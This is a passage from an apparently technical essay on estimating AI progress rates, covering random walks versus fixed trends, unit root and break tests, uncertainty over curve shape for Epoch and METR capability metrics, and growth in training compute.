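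Correcting for selection requires information about how the models were chosen, such as scores for unreleased models or a rule set in advance for which models an evaluator tests. Without it, an analyst can only state how large the selection effect might be and widen the interval accordingly. If selection could have added anything from 0 to 2 points by the end of the series, the analyst has to reduce the lower limit of every interval for underlying progress by 1.2 points a year.

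## Whether shocks to AI progress fade or persist

The right width for the slope's interval depends on how long shocks to AI progress last, and some may be permanent. If so, scores don't return to a fixed trend line, and the natural estimate of the rate is the change from the first score to the last, divided by the time between them. For the thirteen record-setting releases, that estimate is 14.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 7.2 to 22.5, more than five times as wide as the naive interval. Benchmark noise probably makes this interval too wide, but thirteen releases are too few to tell by how much.

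### A late model and a lasting breakthrough

Suppose a training run fails and a company releases its next model three months late. Meanwhile, its supply of chips keeps growing and researchers elsewhere keep publishing. The company's following model benefits from both, so scores soon return to where they would have been without the delay. A series is trend-stationary if every shock to it fades like this.

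Now suppose a company discovers a training method that adds three points to a model's score. Rivals copy it, every later model starts from the higher level, and nothing pulls scores back down. If all shocks are of this kind, the series is a random walk with drift:

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + \beta\,\Delta_i + \eta_i,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the time since the previous release, $\beta$ is the drift, or average rate of progress, and $\eta_i$ is a shock that nobody could have predicted. Each score builds on the last, so the shocks accumulate.

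If deviations from a line follow $u_i = \rho u_{i-1} + \varepsilon_i$, they fade when the lag coefficient $\rho$ is between 0 and 1 and never fade when $\rho$ equals 1. Econometricians call the second case a unit root, because the equation $1-\rho z = 0$ then has the solution $z=1$. The dynamic regression's 95% interval for $\rho$ is −0.59 to 0.99, which narrowly excludes 1.

The distinction matters most for long forecasts. If progress follows a fixed line, a future model's random deviation from that line adds the same uncertainty at any horizon. If progress follows a random walk, each month adds new shocks that never fade, so uncertainty grows with the horizon. *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series* (Stock and Watson, 1988) illustrates this with US output per person. It extends one line fitted to the 1950s and another fitted to the 1960s as far as 1987. The two forecasts were not close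 to each other or to actual output, and bands of two standard deviations did not give a reliable range.

AI progress probably includes both shocks that fade and shocks that persist. GPT-5 Pro scored 2.2 points below the fitted line, but GPT-5.2 Pro was back on it 65 days later, so the shortfall looks temporary. The gains from reasoning training, however, have shown no sign of fading.

### Fitting a line to a random walk

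A straight line fits a random walk surprisingly well, even one with no drift. *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (Nelson and Kang, 1983) found that the fit has an $R^2$ of around 0.44, whatever the length of the series. The residuals vary only about 14% as much as the original series, so the scatter looks small. Conventional tests therefore find trends that don't exist, and a Cochrane-Orcutt correction only partly helps.

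The residuals also appear to contain a cycle. *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (Nelson and Kang, 1981) showed that its period is about 0.83 of the sample length. In a 635-day series, the cycle would last about 17 months, and someone could easily mistake it for a boom and lull in AI research.

When shocks persist, the naive standard error is too small, and the error grows with the number of observations. For $n$ evenly spaced observations with shocks of variance $\sigma^2$, the fitted slope has a variance of about $6\sigma^2/(5n)$, while the naive formula gives about $4\sigma^2/(5n^2)$ on average. The true standard error is therefore about $\sqrt{1.5n}$ times the naive one. The ratio is about 4 for thirteen observations (3.9 on the actual release dates) and 12 for a hundred.

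Phillips and Durlauf worked out the large-sample theory behind these results in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* (1988). They showed that standard F tests distinguish poorly between a trend and a random walk, but that the Durbin-Watson statistic is informative. For thirteen evenly spaced points from a random walk, the statistic would be about 1.0. For the record-setting releases it is 1.90, which is evidence against a pure random walk. But measurement noise also raises the statistic, so a value of 1.90 doesn't rule out a random walk measured with noise.

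### The drift and its standard error

To estimate the drift, add up all the steps between releases. The scores in the middle cancel, leaving

$$y_{\text{last}} - y_{\text{first}} = \beta T + \sum \eta_i,$$

where $T$ is the total elapsed time. Dividing by $T$ gives the estimate:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{y_{\text{last}} - y_{\text{first}}}{T}.$$

Its error is the sum of the shocks divided by $T$. If shocks arrive steadily, so that a gap of length $\Delta_i$ brings shocks with variance $\sigma^2\Delta_i$, their sum has variance $\sigma^2 T$. Dividing by $T^2$ and taking the square root gives

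$$SE(\hat\beta) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

The middle scores matter only for estimating $\sigma$. With twelve steps $d_i$ between the thirteen scores,

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{i=1}^{12}\frac{(d_i-\hat\beta\Delta_i)^2}{\Delta_i}.$$

Applied to the scores that Epoch AI publishes, the formulas give these new results. The record rose by 25.84 points in 635 days, or 14.9 points a year. The estimate of $\sigma$ is 4.6 points over a year, and $T$ is 1.74 years, so the standard error is $4.6/\sqrt{1.74}$, or 3.5. The multiplier for 11 degrees of freedom is 2.20, which gives the interval of 7.2 to 22.5. (The earlier interval of 6 to 21, for shocks that never fade, counted each release as one equal step.)

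More releases within the same 21 months would barely reduce the standard error, because it depends on elapsed time. Lowering it to the naive 0.63 would take about 53 years of data.

The estimate also depends heavily on two scores. If o1-mini's score, which is quite uncertain, were one point higher, the estimate would fall by 0.58 points a year, twice the effect the same change would have on the fitted line.

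Benchmark noise also affects $\sigma$, because the formula treats every unexpected movement as a lasting shock, including those that come from mismeasuring a model. The jump from Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3, which may be a measurement error, accounts for 31% of the estimated shock variance.

The record filter has the opposite effect, because it removes downward steps and so makes $\sigma$ smaller. With these estimates, a model released 16 days after a record has about a one-in-four chance of scoring below that record.

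### A random walk plus noise

A better model separates lasting shocks from temporary ones. Let $\mu_i$ be the level that later models inherit, and let $e_i$ be everything that affects only one score:

$$\mu_i = \mu_{i-1} + \beta\,\Delta_i + \eta_i, \qquad y_i = \mu_i + e_i.$$

If $e_i$ has variance $r$, each step has variance $\sigma^2\Delta_i + 2r$, because both of its end points contain noise. Neighbouring steps share a release, and a score that is too high makes the step up to it too large and the next step too small. This gives neighbouring steps a covariance of $-r$. Their correlation would be $-r/(2r)$, or −0.5, if there were only noise, and zero if there were only lasting shocks.

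The correlation for the twelve steps, scaled to allow for their different gaps, is −0.52, with a sampling error of about 0.29. This suggests a good deal of temporary variation. Some of it could be luck that affects one model and disappears by the next release, which has the same effect as measurement error.

If $\sigma$ is zero, the model is a fixed line with independent scatter, and if $r$ is zero, it is the pure random walk. The table shows these two models and two in between, all fitted to the thirteen scores. The last column gives each model's likelihood (how probable it makes the scores) relative to that of the fixed line.

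| Model | Temporary scatter (SD, points) | Lasting shocks over a year (SD, points) | Slope (points a year) | Standard error | 95% interval | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line | 1.2 | 0 | 14.2 | 0.63 | 12.8 to 15.6 | 1 |
| Best-fitting mixture | 0.9 | 1.8 | 14.6 | 1.5 | 11.3 to 17.9 | 1.7 |
| Mixture with larger lasting shocks | 0.7 | 2.9 | 14.8 | 2.3 | 9.8 to 19.8 | 1.2 |
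| Pure random walk | 0 | 4.6 | 14.9 | 3.5 | 7.2 to 22.5 | 0.3 |

The pure random walk fits worst, as expected, because the scores contain noise. The other three rows fit almost equally well, even though their standard errors range from 0.63 to 2.3, and the best-fitting mixture has an advantage because it was chosen to fit the data. An analyst who thinks that some breakthroughs last but has no view on their size could reasonably use 11 to 18 points a year as a working interval. It isn't an honest interval over all these models, because it treats the estimated size of the lasting shocks as known.

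All four rows assume that measurement errors are independent between models. Allowing for the shared errors in Epoch's index would widen every interval in the table.

### What other technologies suggest

One series contains so little information that it makes sense to look at other technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, industrial chemicals and beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Many of the series had only 15 or 20 points, too few to test individually, so they assumed that the logarithm of every cost follows a random walk with drift and pooled the forecast errors. They let each technology have its own drift and its own size of shock.

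To mimic real forecasting, they picked a starting year, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, and extended it up to 20 years ahead. The drift estimate used only the first and last costs of that period. They repeated the exercise for every possible starting year, which gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

The error of a forecast $\tau$ years ahead has two parts:

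$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu-\hat\mu) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau} n_i.$$

One part comes from misjudging the drift $\mu$, and the other is the sum of the new shocks $n_i$. If the shocks have standard deviation $K$ and the drift comes from $m$ yearly changes, the variances of the two parts are $K^2\tau^2/m$ and $K^2\tau$. Because $K$ is also an estimate, the average squared error in units of the estimated $K$ is larger:

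$$\text{average of } \mathcal{E}^2/\hat K^2 \;=\; \tau\left(1+\frac{\tau}{m}\right)\cdot\frac{m-1}{m-3}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every technology, which is why Farmer and Lafond could pool the errors of beer and transistors.

The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the prediction. Farmer and Lafond got a good match by letting a fraction $\theta$ of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change, so that $n_t = v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$, with $\theta = 0.63$. Their tests accepted this value and strongly rejected zero. They note that part of the carry-over may be an artefact, because averaging costs over a year itself creates correlation between yearly changes. Successive steps in the ECI are negatively correlated, so the value of 0.63 probably doesn't apply to AI releases.

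Farmer and Lafond also report that the random walk forecasts better on average than a fitted trend line, especially over short horizons. This shows that deviations persist, but not that they are permanent. A forecast that starts from the latest value will beat one from a fitted line even if deviations fade after a few years. The steady growth of errors out to 20 years is better evidence for lasting shocks. Farmer and Lafond don't claim to have proved the model correct, and they say their series are too short for effective unit root tests.

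Forecasting from cumulative production instead of time doesn't avoid the problem. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that, in the vast majority of cases, their forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

AI progress looks smoother than progress in computer hardware. In the random walk estimate for the thirteen releases, the yearly shock is 0.31 times the yearly drift, and noise inflates that ratio. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the ratio is about 0.5 for transistors and hard disks and 0.8 for memory chips. Either AI progress really has been steadier, or 21 months is too short to have included a large shock.

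The random walk also does better than the fitted line on the forecast for 9 November 2026. Replacing $m$ with the 1.74 years of data gives a forecast of 168.7, with a 95% interval of 161.4 to 176.0. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is inside this interval but outside the line's interval of 164.8 to 171.0. However, the random walk's interval is more than twice as wide, so it is much more likely to contain the result. It also includes scores below the old record of 162.5, which are impossible for a new record.

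### What unit root tests can decide

The standard unit root test, by David Dickey and Wayne Fuller, does not settle which of the two processes is right, because it does not reject a unit root here. The test rejects a unit root if the estimated lag coefficient is too far below 1 for a unit root to be plausible. In the regression with one lag, the estimate is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.35, so the test statistic is $(0.20-1)/0.35$, or −2.3. Rejection at the 5% level requires a statistic below about −3.6 with 25 observations, and lower still with twelve.

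At that standard error, the test would reject a unit root only if the estimated lag coefficient were below about −0.26. If luck vanished completely before the next release, the estimate would average about −0.17, because short series bias it downward. Even then, the test would usually fail to reject a unit root.

The KPSS test starts from the opposite assumption, that shocks fade. It measures how far the running total of the residuals moves away from zero. For the thirteen releases, the version without lags gives 0.137, just under the large-sample cut-off of 0.146 for rejecting that assumption at the 5% level. So neither test rejects its starting assumption, and an analyst could claim support for either process by choosing which test to report.

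Longer series help, but Stock and Watson point out that no finite series can prove that a process has a unit root. A process with a lag coefficient of 0.99 behaves almost exactly like one with a coefficient of 1 for many years, and a single break in an otherwise steady trend can also look like a unit root.

### Intervals meant to work either way

Several methods try to give a valid answer without deciding which process is right. Canjels and Watson use the highest persistence that the data allow, which can produce a wide interval. In their results for economic growth, Algeria's data were compatible with a unit root, and its 95% interval runs from −1.18% to 4.10% a year. The United Kingdom's data showed that deviations fade, and its interval runs from 2.07% to 2.44%. In their simulations, coverage was close to the stated level when shocks never faded. When shocks faded slowly, coverage was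 above that level, so the intervals were wider than necessary.

Timothy Vogelsang's 1998 test, a forerunner of the trend tests he developed with Helle Bunzel, applies the same kind of penalty to wandering residuals. Harvey and colleagues instead combine two statistics. Astill, Harvey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Tests for a Linear Trend with an Application to Equity Indices*, give the formula as

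$$z_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,z_0 + \lambda\,z_1,$$

where $z_0$ comes from the fitted line and $z_1$ from the average step. The weight $\lambda$ depends on a unit root test and a KPSS test. In a long series it approaches 0 if shocks fade and 1 if they don't, so the method automatically switches to the better statistic.

Perron and Yabu (2009), in *Estimating deterministic trends with an integrated or stationary noise component*, estimate the lag coefficient, set it to exactly 1 if the estimate is close enough to 1, and then fit the trend by a form of generalized least squares. In the version that Astill and colleagues describe, "close enough" means within $1/\sqrt{n}$.

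On the thirteen releases, these last two methods disagree about whether shocks persist. With the actual dates and no lags, the weight $\lambda$ is about 0.87, so Harvey and colleagues' method mostly treats the series as a random walk, giving an interval of roughly 10.3 to 18.8 points a year. Perron and Yabu's method treats any lag coefficient above 0.72 as 1. The estimate is 0.20, or about 0.55 after a correction for bias, so the method treats shocks as fading. Its interval is therefore close to the earlier Prais-Winsten intervals of 12.6 to 15.9 and 11.7 to 16.8. Both methods are valid for either process in large samples, but with thirteen observations their switching rules largely determine the interval.

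Even a hundred observations may not be enough. Astill and colleagues simulated series of that length with no trend and used one-sided tests that should wrongly find a trend 5% of the time. The table shows their results, converted to percentages. In the last column, the steps have a correlation of about −0.5, as they do in the ECI.

| Method | Unit root | Lag coefficient 0.95 | Unit root, with negatively correlated steps |
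|---|---|---|---|
| Vogelsang | 4.8% | 2.0% | 22.5% |
| Harvey and colleagues | 11.9% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| Perron and Yabu | 8.9% | 3.1% | 15.7% |

Vogelsang's test is accurate for a plain random walk but finds a false trend more than a fifth of the time when temporary noise hides most of the lasting shocks. It also has less power to detect a real trend. Astill and colleagues applied the tests to monthly values of six American and British share indices. The tests by Harvey and colleagues and by Perron and Yabu found an upward trend in all six. Vogelsang's test found one in only two, and the S&P 500, with almost 64 years of data, was not one of them.

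## When the shape of the trend is in dispute

Every method so far assumes that AI progress has a single underlying rate. If the rate changed between September 2024 and June 2026, the fitted slope of 14.2 points a year is an average over the period, and its interval applies to that average rather than to the rate at the end, which is what most people want to know. Fitting a gentle curve to the thirteen record-setting releases gives a rate of 16.4 points a year in June 2026, with a 95% interval of 11.5 to 21.2. Even if the deviations are independent, this interval is about three and a half times as wide as the naive one.

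### What the slope measures on a curved path

Suppose the true path is a smooth curve $f(t)$, so that the rate of progress at date $t$ is $f'(t)$. A straight line fitted by least squares still has a slope, and on average that slope equals

$$E[b]=\int \omega(t)\,f'(t)\,dt,$$

a weighted average of the rates over the period. The weights $\omega(t)$ add up to 1, and they are largest in the middle of the series. For the thirteen releases, the 255 days between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro are 40% of the period but get 55% of the weight. The last 96 days are 15% of the period and get 8%. (These and the other results for the series are again new calculations from Epoch AI's scores.)

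The interval of 12.8 to 15.6 is therefore for the slope of the best-fitting line over those thirteen dates. Other dates on the same curve would give a different slope.

It is hard to tell from the scores whether the trend is bending. In a quadratic curve fitted to the thirteen releases, the rate rises from 11.8 points a year in September 2024 to 16.4 in June 2026, an increase of 2.6 points a year each year. The 95% interval for that increase is −2.9 to 8.1, so the data are compatible with both a modest slowdown and a rapid acceleration.

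### How a bend passes for luck

If 25 monthly scores contain no random noise and rise at exactly 6 points a year in the first year and 14 in the second, a straight line fitted to them has a slope of 10 points a year. The scores lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, so neighbouring residuals are similar, with a lag-one correlation of 0.86.

The naive 95% interval is 9.1 to 10.9. Newey-West with two lags accounts for some of the correlation and widens the interval to 8.7 to 11.3. Neither interval contains 6 or 14, the only two true rates. Both formulas treat the misfit as random error that would differ in a rerun, but a rerun of this series would produce identical scores.

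Dynamic regression does worse. Scores above the line tend to follow other scores above the line, and the regression models this pattern as persistence. The estimated lag coefficient is 0.99, which implies that shocks almost never fade, even though this series has no shocks. Dividing the trend coefficient by one minus the lag coefficient gives a long-run slope of 58 points a year.

In 1989 Pierre Perron showed that the standard tests usually can't reject a unit root when a series actually fluctuates temporarily around a trend with one break, even if the series is very long. Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser had tested fourteen long American economic series in 1982 and could not reject a unit root in thirteen of them. When Perron allowed for a break in 1929, he rejected a unit root in eleven of the fourteen. His critics replied that he had picked 1929 because he already knew about the Great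 Crash. In 1992 Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews estimated the break date from the data, adjusted the test for that choice, and found weaker evidence against unit roots than Perron had.

A bend in the trend can make shocks look persistent, and a random walk, in which shocks persist, wanders in ways that look like bends. Apparent evidence of either one in AI progress could therefore be evidence of the other.

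### The evidence that progress sped up

In December 2025, Epoch AI looked for a bend in the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 149 models released since December 2021, it kept the 17 that had set records and fitted two straight segments to them that had to meet. It tried 5,000 possible meeting dates and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest sum of squared residuals. The slope nearly doubled at that date, from 8.3 points a year to 15.5.

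The two-segment fit beat a single line on both AIC and BIC, despite its two extra parameters. Epoch also resampled the models and repeated the search on each sample. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

That entire date range falls before the first reasoning models came out on 12 September 2024, which is hard to explain if reasoning models caused the acceleration. One possible explanation is that the fit required the two segments to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper trend, a fit with that constraint would have to start the steeper segment before the jump. Epoch's later trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, extended backwards, cross in about February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models came out.

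Epoch's April 2026 report allowed for a jump in the trend and compared eight curves: a single line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with an automatically chosen break, and five smoothly accelerating curves, ranging from one that barely bends to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off, predicted later scores, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the process. It compared the curves mainly by their average prediction error over the six months after each cut-off.

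Three of the four metrics showed evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted best, but several smooth curves fitted nearly as well on each metric, so Epoch concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. On the fourth metric, built from a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, a single line fitted best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused on training for that. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably.

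Testing on later data guards against overfitting better than AIC does, but it provides fewer independent tests than it seems. The ECI test began with a cut-off in June 2024, which leaves only three or four separate six-month periods. The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, since nobody forecasting in June 2024 would have drawn a separate line for reasoning models.

Epoch got its figures of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others from the same division. It sorted the models with a short hand-made list and counted every release after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. The unrounded slopes differ by 7.8 points a year, with a naive standard error of about 1.3. The difference would still be more than two standard errors from zero if that error were multiplied by 2.6, the correction for a 180-day half-life on the thirteen dates.

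The starting point affects the result more than the correlation does. The non-reasoning line begins with GPT-4 in March 2023, and the next record, set by Claude 3 Opus almost a year later, was only 0.3 points higher. Leaving out GPT-4 raises the non-reasoning slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year, with a naive interval of 9.7 to 11.8, and reduces the speed-up from 2.2 times to 1.3 times. There's no good reason to leave it out, because it did hold the record for that long. But non-reasoning progress was nearly flat for a year and then ran at about 11 points a year, so a single slope of about 6 points a year doesn't describe either period. Some of the acceleration seems to have come before reasoning models, or at least without them.

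METR's results depend on the starting point in a similar way. The doubling times given earlier from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) amount to 1.9 doublings a year since 2019, 2.8 since 2023 and 4.1 since 2024. If the trend were a straight line, later starting points would make the estimates noisier but not systematically faster. However, the three estimates share most of their recent models, so they aren't independent, and METR gives no interval for the last one. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, METR's first suggestion of a faster trend in 2024 was based on six data points. The post treats the update as confirmation but expects the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can't keep growing as quickly. In that case, the faster trend would be temporary.

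### Why searching for a break overstates certainty

A standard test for a change of slope at a known date $k$ compares the sums of squared residuals without and with the bend:

$$F(k)=\frac{SSE_0-SSE(k)}{SSE(k)/(n-3)}.$$

An analyst who tries every possible break date and reports the best one is using the largest of many $F$ values, and some date will look good by chance alone. The estimated change of slope is then too large on average, because the analyst is more likely to pick a date where chance exaggerated it. The usual confidence interval corrects for neither problem, because it is calculated as if the date had been fixed in advance.

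In the thirteen releases, the best-fitting bend falls in late October 2025, with a slope of 12.7 points a year before it and 17.4 after it. If the date had been fixed in advance, a straight trend with independent deviations would have a 7% chance of producing a change at least this large in either direction. Allowing for the search over dates, using a geometric formula that Harold Hotelling published in 1939, raises that chance to about 25%. An analyst who searched in this way and applied the usual 5% cut-off without this correction would find a bend in nearly a fifth of straight trends.

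The remedy is to compare the largest $F$ with the distribution of the maximum $F$ over all the break dates searched. Andrews derived this distribution in 1993 for the sup-F test. In large samples, for a change in one ordinary coefficient, the 5% cut-off rises from 3.8 to almost 9 when the search covers the middle 70% of the sample. Testing for a change in a trend requires different cut-offs. Jushan Bai and Perron extended the approach in 1998 to several breaks at unknown dates, adding one break at a time until the test no longer supports another. Two breaks in a series of thirteen releases would leave four or five per segment.

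Epoch's December result roughly holds after this adjustment. Its AIC values imply an $F$ of about 10 for the April 2024 bend. If the trend were straight and the deviations independent, the chance of an $F$ at least that large, allowing for the search, would be 3 or 4%. If serial correlation made the true standard error of the change just a quarter larger, the chance would be about 10%.

Ho and colleagues tested a simpler detector on artificial data. They simulated model capabilities and benchmark scores, fitted two linear segments by searching for the break between them, and counted an acceleration as detected when the second slope exceeded the first by a set ratio. With moderate noise, the detector usually found a doubling of the rate within two or three months. But it also found accelerations in an average of 38% of the simulations that had none, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on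 the noise and the length of the data. At the average rate, a detection can multiply the odds of a real acceleration by at most 2.6. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging cases that need other evidence. On the real scores, it placed the break in April 2024 and estimated the later slope at 1.95 times the earlier one, just below their threshold of 2.

Serial correlation makes all these tests harder. A run of positive errors can look like a change of slope, so a test that assumes independence finds too many breaks. A HAC variance allows for the correlation, but it can be biased whether the analyst estimates it from the straight line or the broken one. If there is a real break, the straight line's residuals inflate the variance and make the break harder to detect. The broken line's residuals make the variance too small, because the extra segment fits some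 of the noise.

Climate scientists have also argued over whether global warming has sped up since the 1970s. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) applied changepoint models, which search for breaks in a trend, to four temperature records covering 1850 to 2023. Their models allow for correlation between years. In most of the records, they found no change in the warming rate after the 1970s, despite the record heat of 2023. They calculated that the rate would have to rise by at least 55% before a surge became detectable.

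Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf reached the opposite conclusion in a 2026 paper that RealClimate (2026) cites in discussing the dispute. After they removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun, which cause much of the variation from year to year, the acceleration was significant. Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, still urged caution in Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*. The two sides disagreed more about how much of the recent heat to count as noise than about the temperatures themselves. Climate scientists can measure El Niño separately and subtract its estimated effect, but nobody has a comparable measure of luck in AI development.

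### Curves that agree about the past

Choosing between shapes matters most for forecasts. Three shapes fitted to the thirteen releases give these results:

| Shape | AIC (lower is better) | Rate in June 2026 (points a year) | Forecast for 9 Nov 2026 | Forecast for end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 38.9 | 14.2 | 167.9 | 184 |
| Quadratic | 39.6 | 16.4 | 169.6 | 191 |
| Two lines meeting in October 2025 | 38.5 | 17.4 | 170.3 | 190 |

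The three models differ by only about one point in AIC, which is too little to justify preferring any of them. Their forecasts for the end of 2027 differ by up to 7 points, or about half a year of progress at the straight line's rate. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November 2026, above all three forecasts. The quadratic's 95% prediction interval for that date is 164.8 to 174.4, which just includes the score, while the straight line's interval ends at 171.0.

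METR's data leave even more room for disagreement because people extrapolate them further. In the Bayesian refit discussed earlier, straight, quadratic, power-law and saturating paths in the logarithm of the time horizon fit about equally well. They differ in when they reach a horizon of 125 years at 80% reliability, a threshold that some forecasters associate with automated coding. An equal mix of the quadratic and power-law paths reaches it in about April 2031 on average. The straight path takes roughly 1.7 years longer, and the saturating path almost never reaches it.

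An interval computed by assuming one of these shapes leaves out the uncertainty about which shape is right. Averaging the shapes by how well they fit is a common compromise, but when they fit equally well, the weights come from the analyst's prior opinion. Choosing the best-fitting shape and reporting only its interval is worse. Hannes Leeb and Benedikt Pötscher showed in the 2000s that no estimate of the uncertainty after such a choice is reliable across all the possibilities, however large the sample. The problem is worst when the shapes are hard to tell apart, as they are here.

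### A straight line on one scale is a curve on another

Whether progress has accelerated also depends on the scale used to measure capability. If a score $y$ rises at a constant rate $\beta$, then on another scale $g(y)$ the rate is $g'(y)\,\beta$, which is constant only if $g$ is linear.

Nguyen and Fithian found that, in METR's data, tasks that take humans 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A small improvement in ability can therefore carry a model through that whole range of time horizons, whereas the same improvement at two hours lengthens the horizon much less. Frontier models crossed this range in 2024, about when the time horizon is supposed to have accelerated, so steady growth in ability could look like a burst when measured in human working time.

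METR's published horizons mostly avoid this effect because METR's method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so it can't reproduce the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to time, and after simple rescaling those abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). METR's plot may therefore track ability better than time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but warn that longer tasks could contain new flat or steep stretches. A bend in the plot at those lengths might then reflect the tasks more than the models.

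The ECI's scale also has a problem, because its units depend on assuming that every benchmark's score follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. If these benchmarks separate strong models more sharply than the fitted curves allow for, they could stretch the top of the scale and produce a bend in the trend. METR's suite also combines short, simple tasks with longer ones, so the two measures could share this kind of error, and their agreement about 2024 is weaker confirmation than it seems.

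Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the scale. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.67 in December 2024, and GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning model, scored 137.63 more than two months later. No rescaling that keeps models in the same order can put GPT-4.5 ahead of o1. The jump in level is therefore better established than the claim that the later trend is 2.2 times as steep, since that ratio is valid only if a point near 130 is the same size as a point near 150.

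### Intervals with a stated limit on bending

An honest interval for the current rate needs a limit on how fast the rate can change. Suppose the analyst declares that it never changes by more than $M$ points a year over the course of a year, or

$$|f''(t)|\le M.$$

The weighted average date behind the fitted slope is in early August 2025, 307 days (0.84 years) before the last release. The true rate could have moved by at most $0.84M$ since then. This bound holds for every path in the class, so adding $0.84M$ to each side of the interval keeps coverage at 95% or more whenever the original interval had it:

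$$14.2\pm(1.4+0.84M).$$

The figure of 1.4 assumes independent deviations. The last column of the table instead uses the wider margin for deviations with a 180-day half-life. That margin is approximate and still slightly too small.

| Largest change in the rate over a year, $M$ | Rate in June 2026, independent deviations | Rate in June 2026, 180-day half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight line) | 12.8 to 15.6 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
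| 2 | 11.1 to 17.3 | 8.8 to 19.5 |
| 5 | 8.6 to 19.8 | 6.3 to 22.0 |
| 8 | 6.1 to 22.3 | 3.8 to 24.6 |

Armstrong and Kolesár's methods can shorten these intervals somewhat. A bend in the trend can't bias the estimate upward and downward at once, so the interval doesn't need the full allowance for chance on both sides in addition to the allowance for bias. When $M$ is large, giving recent releases more weight can also shorten the interval.

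The extra allowance depends as much on the quantity being estimated as on the limit $M$. For the average rate over the whole period, it is only about $0.1M$, because the line's early and late errors largely offset each other. The estimate of the past average is therefore fairly robust to disputes about the trend's shape. Even with $M$ at 8, the interval for independent deviations widens only from 12.8–15.6 to about 11.9–16.4.

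The data don't determine $M$. The quadratic's estimate of 2.6 depends on the assumption that the rate changes steadily, and even then its interval reaches 8.1. History suggests a large value, because going from 6.4 to 14.2 points a year within a year would require an $M$ of about 8. Someone who thinks the true non-reasoning rate was closer to 11 could defend an $M$ of 3 or 4.

An analyst who doesn't want to defend a number can show the result for each candidate shape, as in the forecast table, with an interval for each. Readers can then see which conclusions depend on the shape, although the set of intervals has guaranteed coverage only if one of the listed shapes is right.

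Neither approach accounts for sudden change unless the analyst explicitly allows for it. A limit on $f''$ rules out an abrupt bend, and a bend just before the last release would barely change the fitted slope. If the rate could have shifted by 8 points a year at any time, including the final week, the interval must widen by 8 points on each side, to roughly 5 to 24 points a year.

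## Training compute and incident counts as different statistical cases

Capability trends have too few observations for any standard error to work well. Training compute and AI incident counts have far more, so the usual methods work better for them. But both have errors that more data can't reduce. Compute estimates rely on the same assumptions about undisclosed training runs, and incident databases count only what journalists and editors record, so the counts can grow at a different rate from harm.

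### Growth in training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Its 90% interval is a factor of 4 to 6 a year, or a doubling time of 4.6 to 6.0 months.

In its compute studies, Epoch fits a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against release date and uses the slope as its estimate. To get an interval, it resamples the models with replacement, refits the line each time and takes the middle range of the slopes. The interval therefore includes the scatter of models around the line, but it leaves out errors in the compute estimates that many models share. It also treats the models as independent, because the bootstrap draws them one at a time. For the Epoch Capabilities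 Index, the bootstrap instead varies the scores and keeps the list of models fixed.

Having many models makes the scatter less important, but even a large sample gives an imprecise estimate of a trend if it covers only two years. Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, and found that training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For models released after February 2022, the interval was 1.5 to 11.8.

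The definition of "frontier" can affect the growth estimate more than the scatter in the data does. Epoch used to count a model as frontier if its compute was well above the average for a two-year window. It now counts models that were in the top ten by compute when they came out. On the same data, the old rule gives growth of 3.7 times a year (90% interval 3.4 to 4.0) and the new one gives 5.3 (4.9 to 5.7), so the intervals don't overlap. The exact cut-off matters less, since any rule from the top 5 to the top 20 gives between 5.15 and 5.44. Leaving out two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, raises the estimated growth since about 2018 from 3.3 to 4.2 times a year.

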